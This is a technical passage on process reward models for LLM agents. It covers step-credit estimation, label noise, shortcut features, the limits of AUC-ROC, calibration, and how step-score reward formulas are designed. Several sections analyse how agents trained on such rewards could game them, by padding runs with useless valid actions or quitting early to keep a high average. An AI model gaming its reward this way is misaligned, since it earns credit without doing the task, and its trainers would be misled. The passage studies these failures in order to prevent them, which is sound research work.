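Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, also start from outcomes but never assign a label to an individual step. Their estimator gives each step a contribution $c_t$, and training makes the contributions in a run add up to its final reward $R$:

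$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t - R\right)^2$$

The sum alone doesn't determine how to divide the credit. For a successful run of four steps, contributions of 0.25 each fit perfectly, and so do 0, 0, 0 and 1. Because the estimator's input includes the history, it could assign zero to every step but the last, then predict there whether the agent has done the task and assign all the credit accordingly. That would fit every run but give the agent nothing beyond an outcome reward. In practice, the estimator seems to learn something more useful. In a comparison on ALFWorld, training with the estimator's rewards produced a better agent than splitting the final reward equally among the steps, which did no better than using the final reward alone.

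The reward for training the agent also includes a rule. Each step earns $c_t + 0.5\,g_t$, where $g_t$ is 1 if the environment could execute the action and 0 otherwise. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model and ten runs per task to train the estimator, the agent solved 79.1% of unfamiliar ALFWorld games, compared with 73.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the final reward. With only the estimator or only the rule, the agent reached 77.6%, so in this test the rule, which takes one line of code, helped as much as the trained estimator. The test set has 134 games, so each part alone gained five games over the baseline, and the two together gained seven.

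The rule also risks rewarding useless actions. Before any discounting, a successful run of ten executable steps receives 5 from the rule but only about 1 from the estimator, so a valid action can add nearly 0.5 even if it is useless. Compared with the baseline, the agent improved most on tasks that took 25 to 29 steps and did worse on those that took fewer than five. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the simplicity of short tasks, but rewarding every valid step could be another cause.

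Some recent work avoids training a separate model on step labels. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* cites biased annotation as a weakness of earlier step rewards and trains an implicit PRM alongside the agent without explicit step labels. *T2SPO* (2026) estimates progress by passing examples from past successful runs to a pretrained regression model with fixed weights. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* scores a step by comparing how likely the action is under an agent already trained with reinforcement learning and under the reference model. These methods remove the labelling rule's bias, but the scores still depend on what earlier training or earlier successes favoured.

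### When wrong labels change the ranking

Random labelling errors do less damage than one might expect. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a step is useful, given everything the model can see. Suppose the rule labels a useful step as bad with probability $\rho_1$ and a useless step as good with probability $\rho_0$. A step can then get a positive label in two ways: it is useful and the rule recognises it, or it is useless and the rule makes a mistake. Since a well-trained PRM predicts the average label, its score is

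$$p = (1-\rho_1)\,\eta + \rho_0\,(1-\eta) = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,\eta$$

As long as $\rho_0 + \rho_1$ is below 1, a higher $\eta$ gives a higher score, so the steps keep their ranking, and choosing the highest-scoring action still selects the one most likely to be useful. However, the scores are closer together than the true probabilities. With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.3$, a step that is useful with probability 0.9 scores 0.64, and one that is useful with probability 0.3 scores 0.28. A cut-off of 0.5 also becomes stricter, because only steps with $\eta$ above 0.67 reach it.

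This guarantee requires the error rates to be the same for every kind of step, and heuristic rules break that condition. A rule based on test results labels useful edits as good much more often than useful file reads. Suppose the rule never labels a useless step as good, so $\rho_0 = 0$, but how often it fails to label a useful step as good depends on the type of step.

| Step | Chance it is useful, $\eta$ | Share of useful steps the rule misses, $\rho_1$ | Learned score, $(1-\rho_1)\,\eta$ |
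|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.9 | 90% | 0.09 |
| Edit the code | 0.3 | 10% | 0.27 |

The PRM now scores the doubtful edit three times as high as the valuable read. It still ranks reads correctly against other reads, and edits against other edits. It misranks only reads against edits, but an agent has to make that comparison whenever it decides whether to keep looking or start editing.

More data doesn't help, because it only estimates the average labels, 0.09 and 0.27, more precisely. A larger model doesn't help either. The PRM can still have a very low test loss, because the test labels contain the same errors.

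If the error rates for each type are known, a designer can recover the true probability by solving the formula for $\eta$:

$$\eta = \frac{p - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

For the read, this gives 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. But the divisor is so small that a small error in $\rho_1$ changes the result a lot. To estimate $\rho_1$, someone has to find useful reads by hand and count how many the rule missed. With 100 such reads, the standard error of an estimate of 90% is 3 percentage points, so the corrected value could easily come out anywhere from 0.69 to 1.29, even though a probability can't exceed 1. With 1,000 reads, the range narrows to about 0.82 to 0.99, but by then the team has done much of the labelling that the rule was supposed to replace. Changing the rule so that it misses fewer useful reads is usually a better use of effort. Another option is to leave unproductive reads out of the training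 data instead of labelling them as bad.

The difference between error rates may also help explain why the two PRMs trained on rule labels had such different results. Ma and colleagues compare one list of files against another, or one proposed location against another, so an error rate that is specific to the stage affects all the candidates equally. Dihan's PRM compares whatever actions the agent proposes, so a bias against one type of action can change the choice. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two systems differ in many other ways.

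### Shortcuts

A PRM can also predict the rule's labels without assessing the step, by relying on features that happen to correlate with good labels, such as the name of the tool. If a SWE-MILE reward above zero counts as a positive label, then in the invented run the search, one of the two file reads and two of the three edits are positive, while the test run and the submission are negative. A model that used only the type of action and predicted each type's most common label would get six of the eight labels right without learning which file to read or which edit to make.

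A PRM can also use a step's position in the run as a shortcut for predicting its label, especially if the labels measure progress so far. Under the invented *ProgRM* recipe, the labels for the eight steps rise from 0.25 to 1, and dividing the step number by eight predicts them with an average error of 0.06. A real PRM isn't given the run's final length, but its input includes the history, whose length is nearly as useful if most runs are similarly long.

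Gadetsky and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in mathematics. They trained a PRM without human labels by having a language model rate proposed error positions for several solutions together. The rating could be spuriously high when the proposed first error was at the same position in every solution, regardless of where the errors really were, so they had to add a correction.

An easy test for shortcuts is to train a very small model on only the tool name and the step number. If it predicts the labels on held-out tasks nearly as well as the PRM does, the PRM may have learned little else. The PRM could still be useful, because some tools really are more useful at certain points, but how well it predicts the labels overall can't show whether it uses the content of a step. Comparing PRM scores only among steps that use the same tool at a similar point in the run shows this more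 clearly.

Pairs of steps with the same history give an even clearer answer. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) built such pairs for logic problems by inserting an error at a chosen step in a chain of deductions that a symbolic prover had verified. They checked that the wrong conclusion didn't follow from the earlier steps, or that the step broke the intended structure, and then recomputed everything after it. Without the recomputation, later steps might contradict the error, and a model could detect the contradiction without recognizing the original mistake. PRMs trained on this data also chose better among eight solutions to logic problems, raising the average score from 0.528 to 0.591 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 with Qwen-2.5-7B.

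Their data also shows why a high share of correctly judged steps can be misleading. GPT-5 classified 86.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 57.5% of the chains. Chi and Wang take such gaps as evidence that finding the first error is a different skill from judging steps. But much of the gap may come from mistakes accumulating across steps. To find a first error at step 4, a model has to judge four steps correctly in a row, which has a probability of about 0.56 (0.866⁴) if the judgments are independent.

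For agents, a pair can be simpler, because a PRM that scores actions before they run doesn't need what happens next as input. In the invented run, a tester could keep the history up to step 2 and offer two actions, opening parser.py and opening setup.py. Both actions use the same tool at the same position, so a PRM that relies on those features gives them about the same score and picks the right one half the time. A program can build thousands of these pairs from the developers' lists of changed files. The reverse test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the reading tool, and checks that the score stays roughly the same.

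Pairs built from the developers' files can reveal a shortcut but not a fault in the labeling rule, because the pairs and the rule use the same answer key. To detect the reversed ranking of reads and edits, a team needs pairs of one read and one edit, with people judging which action was better. Most teams could afford a few hundred of these pairs.

Designers can weaken some shortcuts during training. For example, weighting the examples so that every tool has the same share of positive labels makes the tool name useless as a predictor on its own. The weighting also removes any real difference in usefulness between tools, so it suits a PRM used to compare actions of the same type better than one used to choose between types.

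## Reading AUC-ROC and checking the model before use

Developers usually test a trained PRM by comparing its scores with the rule's labels on held-out tasks. They often summarise the comparison with AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is 1 if every step labelled positive outscores every step labelled negative, and about 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the labels. A high AUC-ROC shows that the PRM agrees with the rule, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the PRM recognises useful steps.

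### From eight scored steps to a curve

Suppose a PRM has scored the eight steps of the invented run. A step counts as positive if its SWE-MILE reward is above zero, so steps 1, 3, 5 and 7 are positive. The developer sets a cut-off and accepts every step that scores at or above it. The true-positive rate is the share of positive steps accepted, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative steps accepted. In the table, the cut-off drops one score at a time.

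| Cut-off | Steps it adds | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 (positive) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 7 (positive), 6 (negative) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 3 (positive) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 1 (positive) | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 (negative) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 4 (negative) | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 8 (negative) | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. Here it starts at the origin, climbs to 0.25, slopes up to the point (0.25, 0.50) because steps 6 and 7 have the same score, climbs to 1 and stays there. The area below it is

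$$0.25 \times \frac{0.25 + 0.50}{2} + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.844$$

Each negative step moves the curve a quarter of the way to the right. The height of the curve over that quarter is the share of positive steps that scored higher than this negative step, with half credit for a tie. The area therefore averages this share over all the negative steps, which gives the probability that a random positive step outscores a random negative one:

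$$\text{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s^+ = s^-)$$

We can check this by counting wins across the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. Step 5 wins all four of its pairs, step 7 wins three and ties one, and steps 3 and 1 win three each. That makes 13.5 out of 16, or 0.844.

How ties are counted matters when a PRM gives many steps the same score. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses the formula above, while the definition in *STEP* (2026) counts only strict wins. Software that followed the *STEP* definition literally would give 13/16, or 0.813, for the same eight steps.

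### What the number leaves out

AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores. If we divide all eight scores by ten, it stays at 0.844, although the scores are now far too low to read as probabilities. Scores are calibrated when they can be read as probabilities, so about 70% of the steps that score around 0.7 should be positive. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort the steps into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and find the gap between the average score and the share of positives in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of steps in each bin.

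A model can rank steps well and still need its scores corrected. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a language-model judge on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with labelled steps. The judge had an AUC-ROC of 0.972 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073, and a correction fitted on only 100 labels cut the ECE to 0.011. A single correction worked across most of the domains tested, but not for code, so a team with coding agents should fit its own correction.

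Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking either. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state after each step how likely the run was to succeed. In ALFWorld, the ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the reward. The agents' average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful runs. Hathidara attributes much of the improvement in calibration to the agents learning that success was rare. A PRM that gave every step a score of 0.057 would be almost perfectly calibrated on this data, but its AUC-ROC would be 0.5.

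AUC-ROC also summarizes performance across every cut-off, but a developer who filters steps has to choose one. In the table, cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.6 both let in one negative step, but 0.8 misses half of the positive steps and 0.6 misses none.

The share of positive steps doesn't enter the calculation at all, and this can make a PRM look much more useful than it is. Suppose 2% of steps are positive, and at the chosen cut-off the true-positive rate is 0.9 and the false-positive rate is 0.1. A PRM that gave only two scores, one on each side of the cut-off, would have an AUC-ROC of 0.90. Precision, the share of accepted steps that are really positive, is

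$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} = 0.155$$

In 1,000 steps, the PRM accepts 18 of the 20 positives along with 98 negatives. If each accepted step earns a reward, about five in six rewards go to negatives. With equal numbers of positive and negative steps, the same two rates would give a precision of 0.9. Positives can be nearly this rare under strict labels, since only one step in twelve changed the repository in the SWE-MILE training run described earlier, and most of those changes presumably fixed no test. *STEP* therefore also reports the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve shows how precision changes as the cut-off falls, and it depends on the share of positives.

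### A hundred invented steps

Most seriously, AUC-ROC does not measure whether the labels are correct. Another invented test set has 30 edits and 70 file reads. The rule marks 20 of the edits positive and everything else negative. The PRM has learned only to detect edits, so it scores every edit 1 and every read 0.

There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a positive and a negative step. The PRM wins the 20 × 70 pairs of a positive edit and a read, and ties the 20 × 10 pairs of a positive and a negative edit:

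$$\frac{20 \times 70 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 20 \times 10}{1600} = 0.94$$

This looks like an excellent result for a PRM that can't tell a good edit from a bad one.

Suppose the rule was right about the edits, but 40 of the 70 reads were actually useful. That makes 60 useful steps and 40 useless ones, or 2,400 pairs of a useful step and a useless one. The PRM scores the useful step higher in the 600 pairs of a useful edit and a useless read, and lower in the 400 pairs of a useful read and a useless edit. It gives both steps the same score in the 200 pairs of two edits and the 1,200 pairs of two reads. Each tie counts as half, so the PRM's AUC-ROC against usefulness is (600 + 700)/2,400, or 0.54, barely better than chance.

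We can calculate the same two figures for a scorer that copies the rule exactly and for a perfect judge that scores useful steps 1 and useless steps 0.

| Scorer | AUC-ROC against the rule | AUC-ROC against usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Detects edits | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Copies the rule | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Judges usefulness perfectly | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A developer who ranked these by agreement with the rule would put the perfect judge last. High agreement is therefore no evidence that the rule is right, and low agreement isn't always evidence against the PRM.

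A developer can catch the edit detector without any new labels by calculating AUC-ROC separately for each type of step. Among the 30 edits, every pair is tied, so the AUC-ROC is 0.5. Among the reads, it is undefined because the rule marked none of them positive. That is also a warning, since a PRM can't learn which reads are useful from labels that are all the same. Somebody has to look at the reads themselves to find that 40 of them were useful, because the rule's labels can't show it.

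### Pairs from different tasks

Most test sets pool steps or runs from many tasks, so most of the pairs that AUC-ROC compares come from different tasks. A scorer can rank these pairs correctly by recognising which tasks are easy. The evidence for this comes mainly from models that predict whether a whole run will fail, but AUC-ROC is calculated the same way for steps.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two real bug-fixing tasks, each attempted ten times by the same agent. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate, ignoring what happened in the run, has an AUC-ROC of 0.90 when all 20 runs are pooled. Within either task, its AUC-ROC is 0.5 because every run gets the same score.

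They split the pooled figure into two parts:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same agent at the same task. It was below 0.07% in their data, so the pooled AUC-ROC barely measured whether a predictor could tell a good run from a bad one at the same task. On 80,000 coding runs, a predictor that used only failure rates reached a pooled AUC-ROC of 0.945. A predictor that used the first five turns of each run reached 0.686 pooled but only 0.543 within tasks. Its within-task figure rose to 0.653 after twenty turns, so the runs did contain some information, though it came late. In a simulation with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped only when the within-task AUC-ROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

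If each task has only one run, $w$ is zero for run-level predictions. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that even a high pooled figure then can't show whether the predictor learned anything from the attempt itself. Step labels do provide pairs from the same task, because a single run usually contains both positive and negative steps, but in a test set of 200 similar tasks, only about one pair in 200 would be of this kind. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found a similar pattern in question answering, where one measure of a model's certainty had an AUC-ROC of 0.799 when pooled and 0.583 within questions.

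Differences between agents can also inflate AUC-ROC. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) compared runs of seven models on the same coding issues. Knowing only which model had made each run gave a within-issue AUC-ROC of 0.72, while predictors that read the runs reached about 0.61. These predictors were right in 68% to 69% of pairs where the generally weaker model had failed, but in only 42% of pairs where the stronger model had failed. They had apparently learned to recognise the models. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a predictor that rated every task equally difficult still reached an AUC-ROC of 0.715, because the agents differed in ability. This matters for PRMs because their training and test data often come from several agents.

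A step's position in the run can also produce a high AUC-ROC. Hathidara gave every step the label of its run's outcome and predicted the label from only the step number and the length of the output. The AUC-ROC was 0.787 in ALFWorld, 0.855 in TextWorld (another text game) and 0.799 in WebShop. The trained agents' stated confidence reached 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850, so it beat this baseline only in WebShop. After Hathidara statistically removed the effect of step number and length, the confidence still had an AUC-ROC of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so part of its signal didn't depend on position.

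All of these problems call for the same remedy, which is to compare only steps that share a task, an agent and a type. Let group $g$ have $P_g$ positive steps, $N_g$ negative steps and an AUC-ROC of $A_g$. The average, weighted by the number of pairs, is

$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_g P_g N_g A_g}{\sum_g P_g N_g}$$

Groups with only one kind of label drop out of the calculation, and developers should report how many did. If too few groups remain, developers can run two separate calculations, one holding the task fixed and the other holding the type fixed. Neither calculation replaces the human-judged pairs of reads and edits described in the previous section.

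### Predicting success is not the same as judging steps

Papers on PRMs sometimes report an AUC-ROC for predicting whether a run succeeds, computed by combining each run's step scores into one number and comparing it with the outcome. This can differ greatly from the AUC-ROC for steps. A scorer that gives every step 0.9 in successful runs and 0.1 in failed ones predicts success perfectly but can't tell any two steps of a run apart. Conversely, a scorer that ranks the steps perfectly within each run may give successful and failed runs the same average.

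*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* scores steps without a trained PRM and reports run-level AUC-ROC. The table below shows how well its score, the progress advantage, predicted success on two customer-service domains of τ²-bench. The last column shows the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge.

| Domain | Agent | Progress advantage | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 runs) | Gemma4-4B | 0.865 | 0.615 |
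| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 |
| | Olmo3-7B | 0.799 | 0.715 |
| Retail (114 runs) | Gemma4-4B | 0.690 | 0.852 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| | Olmo3-7B | 0.664 | 0.656 |

The progress advantage did well for a score that needs no labels. It beat every trained reward model in the comparison except one, which did slightly better with Olmo3-7B in the retail domain. The claim in the paper's introduction that it beat all baselines is too strong, because Sonnet did much better for three of the four agents in retail.

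The samples are also small. The Gemma agent solved 34% of the airline tasks, which would mean 17 successes and 33 failures. With those counts, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.98 for the AUC-ROC of 0.865. The scores were combined using whichever method worked best for each application, which tends to raise the figures, but the paper reports that a single fixed method still beat the baselines.

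More importantly, the test used one run per task, so every pair compared runs of different tasks. The figures could be partly due to the progress advantage recognising difficult requests. They don't show that it can pick the better of two attempts at the same task, let alone the better of two steps. However, the paper also reports that choosing among eight runs of the same airline task by progress advantage raised the Gemma agent's success rate to 48%, from an average of 34.5% across the eight. A separate test measured how well methods could find the step containing the decisive error in a failed multi-agent run. On one of two datasets, the progress advantage came close to a model trained for this, but the task was hard for every method.

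*RLAnything* (2026) separates the two measures. For agents that operate a computer, its "process accuracy" compares step scores with labels from a stronger language model, and its "outcome accuracy" compares the scores with the result of the run. The first measure therefore still doesn't check the scores against human judgement.

### Whether accuracy predicts the result of training

Even an accurate scorer can make an agent perform worse when the agent has to react to it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict failure from an agent's steps. It had an AUC-ROC of 0.94 on held-out samples. When it predicted failure with a probability above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or gave the agent a warning. On HotpotQA, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7's stayed at 70%.

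The 0.94 deserves some suspicion, because the 1,372 held-out samples came from only 21 tasks. But Vasudev and colleagues argue that the bigger problem was how the agents took the interruptions. If an agent fails at a share $p$ of tasks without the critic, and interventions rescue a share $r$ of those failures and spoil a share $d$ of the successes, its success rate changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

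A pilot on 50 tasks is enough for a rough estimate. In ALFWorld, one agent had $p$ = 0.89, $r$ = 0.12 and $d$ = 0.56, for which the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best-supported gain was 2.8 points. The formula does not include AUC-ROC, although a better critic should improve $r$ and $d$.

The same question arises when training against a reward model. Most of the evidence comes from chat models whose reward model scores whole answers, so it applies to step rewards only by analogy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against six different reward models, using a seventh, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. Accuracy here means the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that the reward model ranks correctly, so it is closely related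 to within-task AUC-ROC.

Five of the reward models had learned from different mixtures of data. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, but the team had built it to give different answers nearly the same score. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models, because reinforcement learning works from differences between scores. If all the answers the model being trained is likely to give score about the same, it has little to learn from, however well the scores are ordered. Razin and colleagues call the spread of these scores the reward variance, and prove that training must be slow when this variance is low.

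After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the trained model's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of accuracy and reward variance. These numbers are illustrations more than estimates, because they come from six reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect. Razin and colleagues say that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared, and that accurate ones are usually harder to exploit in long training. GRPO may also weaken the effect, because dividing by the standard deviation within each group cancels a uniform shrinking of the scores.

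The comparison between the answers of the model being trained and those of other models is perhaps more useful in practice. The reward model trained only on other models' answers was right on 76% of pairs of such answers, but on only 59% of pairs from the model being trained. The reward model trained only on that model's answers was right on 63% of the first kind of pair and 66% of the second, and training with it produced a better model. A PRM's AUC-ROC on a public benchmark could mislead in the same way if the benchmark's runs come from other agents.

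Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up with more reward models. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They argue that some ranking errors do no harm. If the reward model puts a bad answer above a good one but scores both below the current average, training makes both less likely. A version of accuracy that doesn't penalize such errors usually predicted the gain better, but still not well.

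Some scoring errors help. In Shang and colleagues' theory, a model that often gives mediocre answers and rarely gives excellent ones can get stuck on the mediocre ones if they earn partial credit, and scoring them too low avoids this. In an experiment where each answer had to satisfy two constraints, giving half credit for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete answers led it to learn both. They found no such problem when the two constraints were about equally hard at the start.

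*RoboReward* (2026), however, found a strong positive correlation between the accuracy of reward models and training results in simulated robot tasks. It measured accuracy by the average size of the error in the reward, so a model that gave all its rewards within a narrow range would have done badly on this measure as well as in training. That may explain much of the disagreement. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also claims that scores on its benchmark correlate with training results much better than scores on other benchmarks do.

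*SWE-RM* (2025) concludes that a reward model for software agents must have a good AUC-ROC and a low calibration error, especially for reinforcement learning, as well as pick the best of several runs. Its reward model scores runs without executing tests. Training with these scores raised the share of issues solved at the first attempt by three percentage points compared with training on test feedback. This is direct evidence for agents, but it concerns scores for whole runs rather than individual steps.

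A low AUC-ROC against good labels is therefore a sound reason to reject a PRM, while a high one only justifies a short trial training run. Before that trial, it is worth checking how much the PRM's scores vary between runs of the same task, which takes almost no compute.

### Checking against hand labels

The check that would have revealed the edit detector requires a few hundred steps and people who can judge them. Public human labels, such as those in AgentProcessBench, are useful for practicing the check, but they come from other agents and tasks.

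1. Take recent runs from the agent that will be trained, on tasks the PRM hasn't seen.
2. Sort the steps by type, for example reads and searches, edits, and test runs. Draw 200 at random from each, with no more than one or two from any run.
3. Have two people label each step as useful or not, from what the agent knew at the time. Hide the rule's label and the PRM's score from them.
4. For each type, count how many useful steps the rule marked negative and how many useless steps it marked positive.
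5. Calculate the PRM's AUC-ROC against the human labels, within each type and between types, and its precision and calibration at the scores that will matter in training.
6. Train briefly, then repeat the check on runs from the trained agent.

Sampling equal numbers of each step type gives enough examples to assess the rarer types, but it distorts overall figures. If reads make up 70% of real steps, they should have 70% of the weight in any overall precision or error rate.

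The sample size follows from the confidence interval. If a share $p$ of $n$ steps has some property, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Steps counted | Margin at a rate of 50% | Margin at a rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±8 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±4 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±3 points |

How reliably the team can estimate the rule's miss rate depends on the number of useful steps in the sample. In the example of 100 steps, four in seven reads were useful, so 200 labelled reads would contain about 114 useful ones. The rule would have missed all of them, so the team could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses at least 97% of useful reads. Even 20 labelled reads would have been enough to alert the team to the problem.

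Steps from the same run tend to be good or bad together, so taking many steps from each run makes the sample less informative. If a team draws $m$ steps from each run and the correlation between steps in the same run is $\rho$, then $n$ steps give about as much information as $n/(1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With ten steps per run and a correlation of 0.2, 200 steps are equivalent to about 71 independent ones.

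AUC-ROC also has a wide margin of error at these sample sizes. With 100 useful and 100 useless steps and an AUC-ROC of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.82. Two PRMs that differ by 0.03 could easily rank in the opposite order on another sample, although scoring the same steps with both makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

A random sample may contain few of the steps that the PRM scores highest, and training will make those steps more common. Another 100 steps from the top of the PRM's ranking are therefore worth labelling, as a separate sample, to measure precision among them.

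The last step of the procedure matters because training changes the steps that the PRM scores. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) trained a simulated robot using only a reward model's verdicts, and repeatedly compared them with the simulator's record of success. After about 300 updates, true success stopped rising and later fell. The reward model's precision began to drop, and its false-positive rate stayed high. In another run, the team stopped training after 200 updates.

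The same thing would happen with the edit detector. If the trained agent makes 60 edits in every 100 steps instead of 30, but still only 20 of them are good, precision falls from 20/30, or 67%, to 20/60, or 33%, although the PRM hasn't changed. Its AUC-ROC against the rule also falls, from 0.94 to 0.75, because many more of the pairs now compare two edits. With 100 freshly labelled edits from each stage of training, each precision estimate would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so a drop this large would be unmistakable.

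## Turning step scores into reward

Even an accurate PRM only produces scores. To train an agent, a developer also needs a formula that turns a run's scores into reward, and the same scores can encourage quite different behaviour under different formulas. This also applies when the scores come directly from a rule or a language-model judge.

### Sums, averages and penalties

The PRM scores used to draw the ROC curve were 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 for the eight steps of the invented run. The table compares this run with two others. In the padded run, the agent opens utils.py four more times before it submits, and the PRM gives each repeat the same 0.5 as the first visit. In the abandoned run, the agent takes only steps 1, 3 and 5, which fix test A, and then gives up. The last column shows the sum after subtracting 1 from every score, so each step lowers the total by the amount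 its score falls short of 1.

| Run | Steps | Sum | Average | Sum after subtracting 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | 4.8 | 0.60 | −3.2 |
| Padded | 12 | 6.8 | 0.57 | −5.2 |
| Abandoned | 3 | 2.2 | 0.73 | −0.8 |

None of the three formulas ranks the complete run first. The padded run has the highest sum, while the abandoned run has the highest average and the smallest penalty. Adding an outcome reward of 1 for success corrects the ranking by average, with 1.60 for the complete run, 1.57 for the padded one and 0.73 for the abandoned one. The padded run still has the highest sum, though, and the abandoned run still has the smallest penalty.

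The sum and the penalty differ only in where zero lies. If a developer subtracts a constant $b$ from every score $s_t$ in a run of $T$ steps, the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(s_t - b) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t - bT$$

Subtracting the constant $b$ penalizes each step. With the outcome reward included, the complete run ranks highest only if $b$ is between 0.5 and 0.72. Below 0.5, each extra look at utils.py adds reward, and above 0.72, giving up gets a higher reward than completing the run. Other runs would have other limits, and there may be no value of $b$ that suits them all. AUC-ROC can't help choose $b$, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the scores. GRPO's comparison between runs doesn't cancel the penalty, because runs in the same group have different lengths.

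Large penalties harm information-gathering steps most, because a strict rule labels those steps negative. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, a search would raise the chance of success by 0.05, and a negative label subtracts 0.1. The search adds 0.05 to the expected reward but incurs a penalty of 0.1, so an agent trained on this reward learns not to search. Searching would raise the expected reward only if the penalty were less than 0.05 or success earned more than 2.

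Small per-step penalties also add up. If an agent is likely to need 20 more steps, at a penalty of 0.02 each, continuing lowers its total reward by 0.4. If success earns a reward of 1, the agent gets more reward on average by stopping whenever its chance of success is below 40%. A per-step penalty is harmless in a maze that the agent can leave only by reaching the goal, because it only encourages a shorter route, but most language-model agents can end a run at any time.

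Averaging the step scores encourages early stopping for a different reason. A step raises the average only if it scores above the average so far. In the complete run, even submitting lowers the average, from 0.66 to 0.60. An agent that is unlikely to solve a task can keep a high average by stopping before it makes mistakes.

Giving up early also gave the weakest agent in Fan and colleagues' data its relatively high share of correct steps. This shows that an average can make a weak agent look good, but it doesn't show how quickly training would teach an agent to quit.

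### Bounded totals and the outcome reward

A developer can also cap the total reward from steps. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to check parts of an agent's work, such as whether its evidence appears in the source it retrieved. The results are used directly as reward, without a PRM. Each check has a weight, and the weights in a run add up to at most 1, so an agent can't accumulate unlimited reward by taking more steps. Steps with nothing to check don't count, and failed checks earn zero.

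Dividing a fixed total weight among a run's checks removes the incentive for endless padding, but, like averaging, it can reward an agent for doing less that the rules can check. If the checks have equal weight, a run that passes its only check gets 1, while a run that passes nine out of ten gets 0.9.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether step rewards can replace the outcome reward. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions and gave step rewards for matching the annotated supporting evidence. Step rewards alone evidently did little to teach the agent to answer questions, raising accuracy only from the untrained agent's 46.8% to 47.3%. Outcome rewards alone raised it to 57.7%, and both together raised it to 61.4%. The combination reached 60.2% when the step rewards came from rules that didn't need annotated evidence, and 58.3% when they came from a language-model judge.

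The relative weight of the two rewards may matter less than expected. Suppose the reward for a run is $wE + (1-w)S$, where $E$ is the outcome, $w$ is its weight and $S$ is the total of the step rewards. If all runs in a GRPO group have the same outcome, subtracting the group mean removes $wE$. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the factor $1-w$, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

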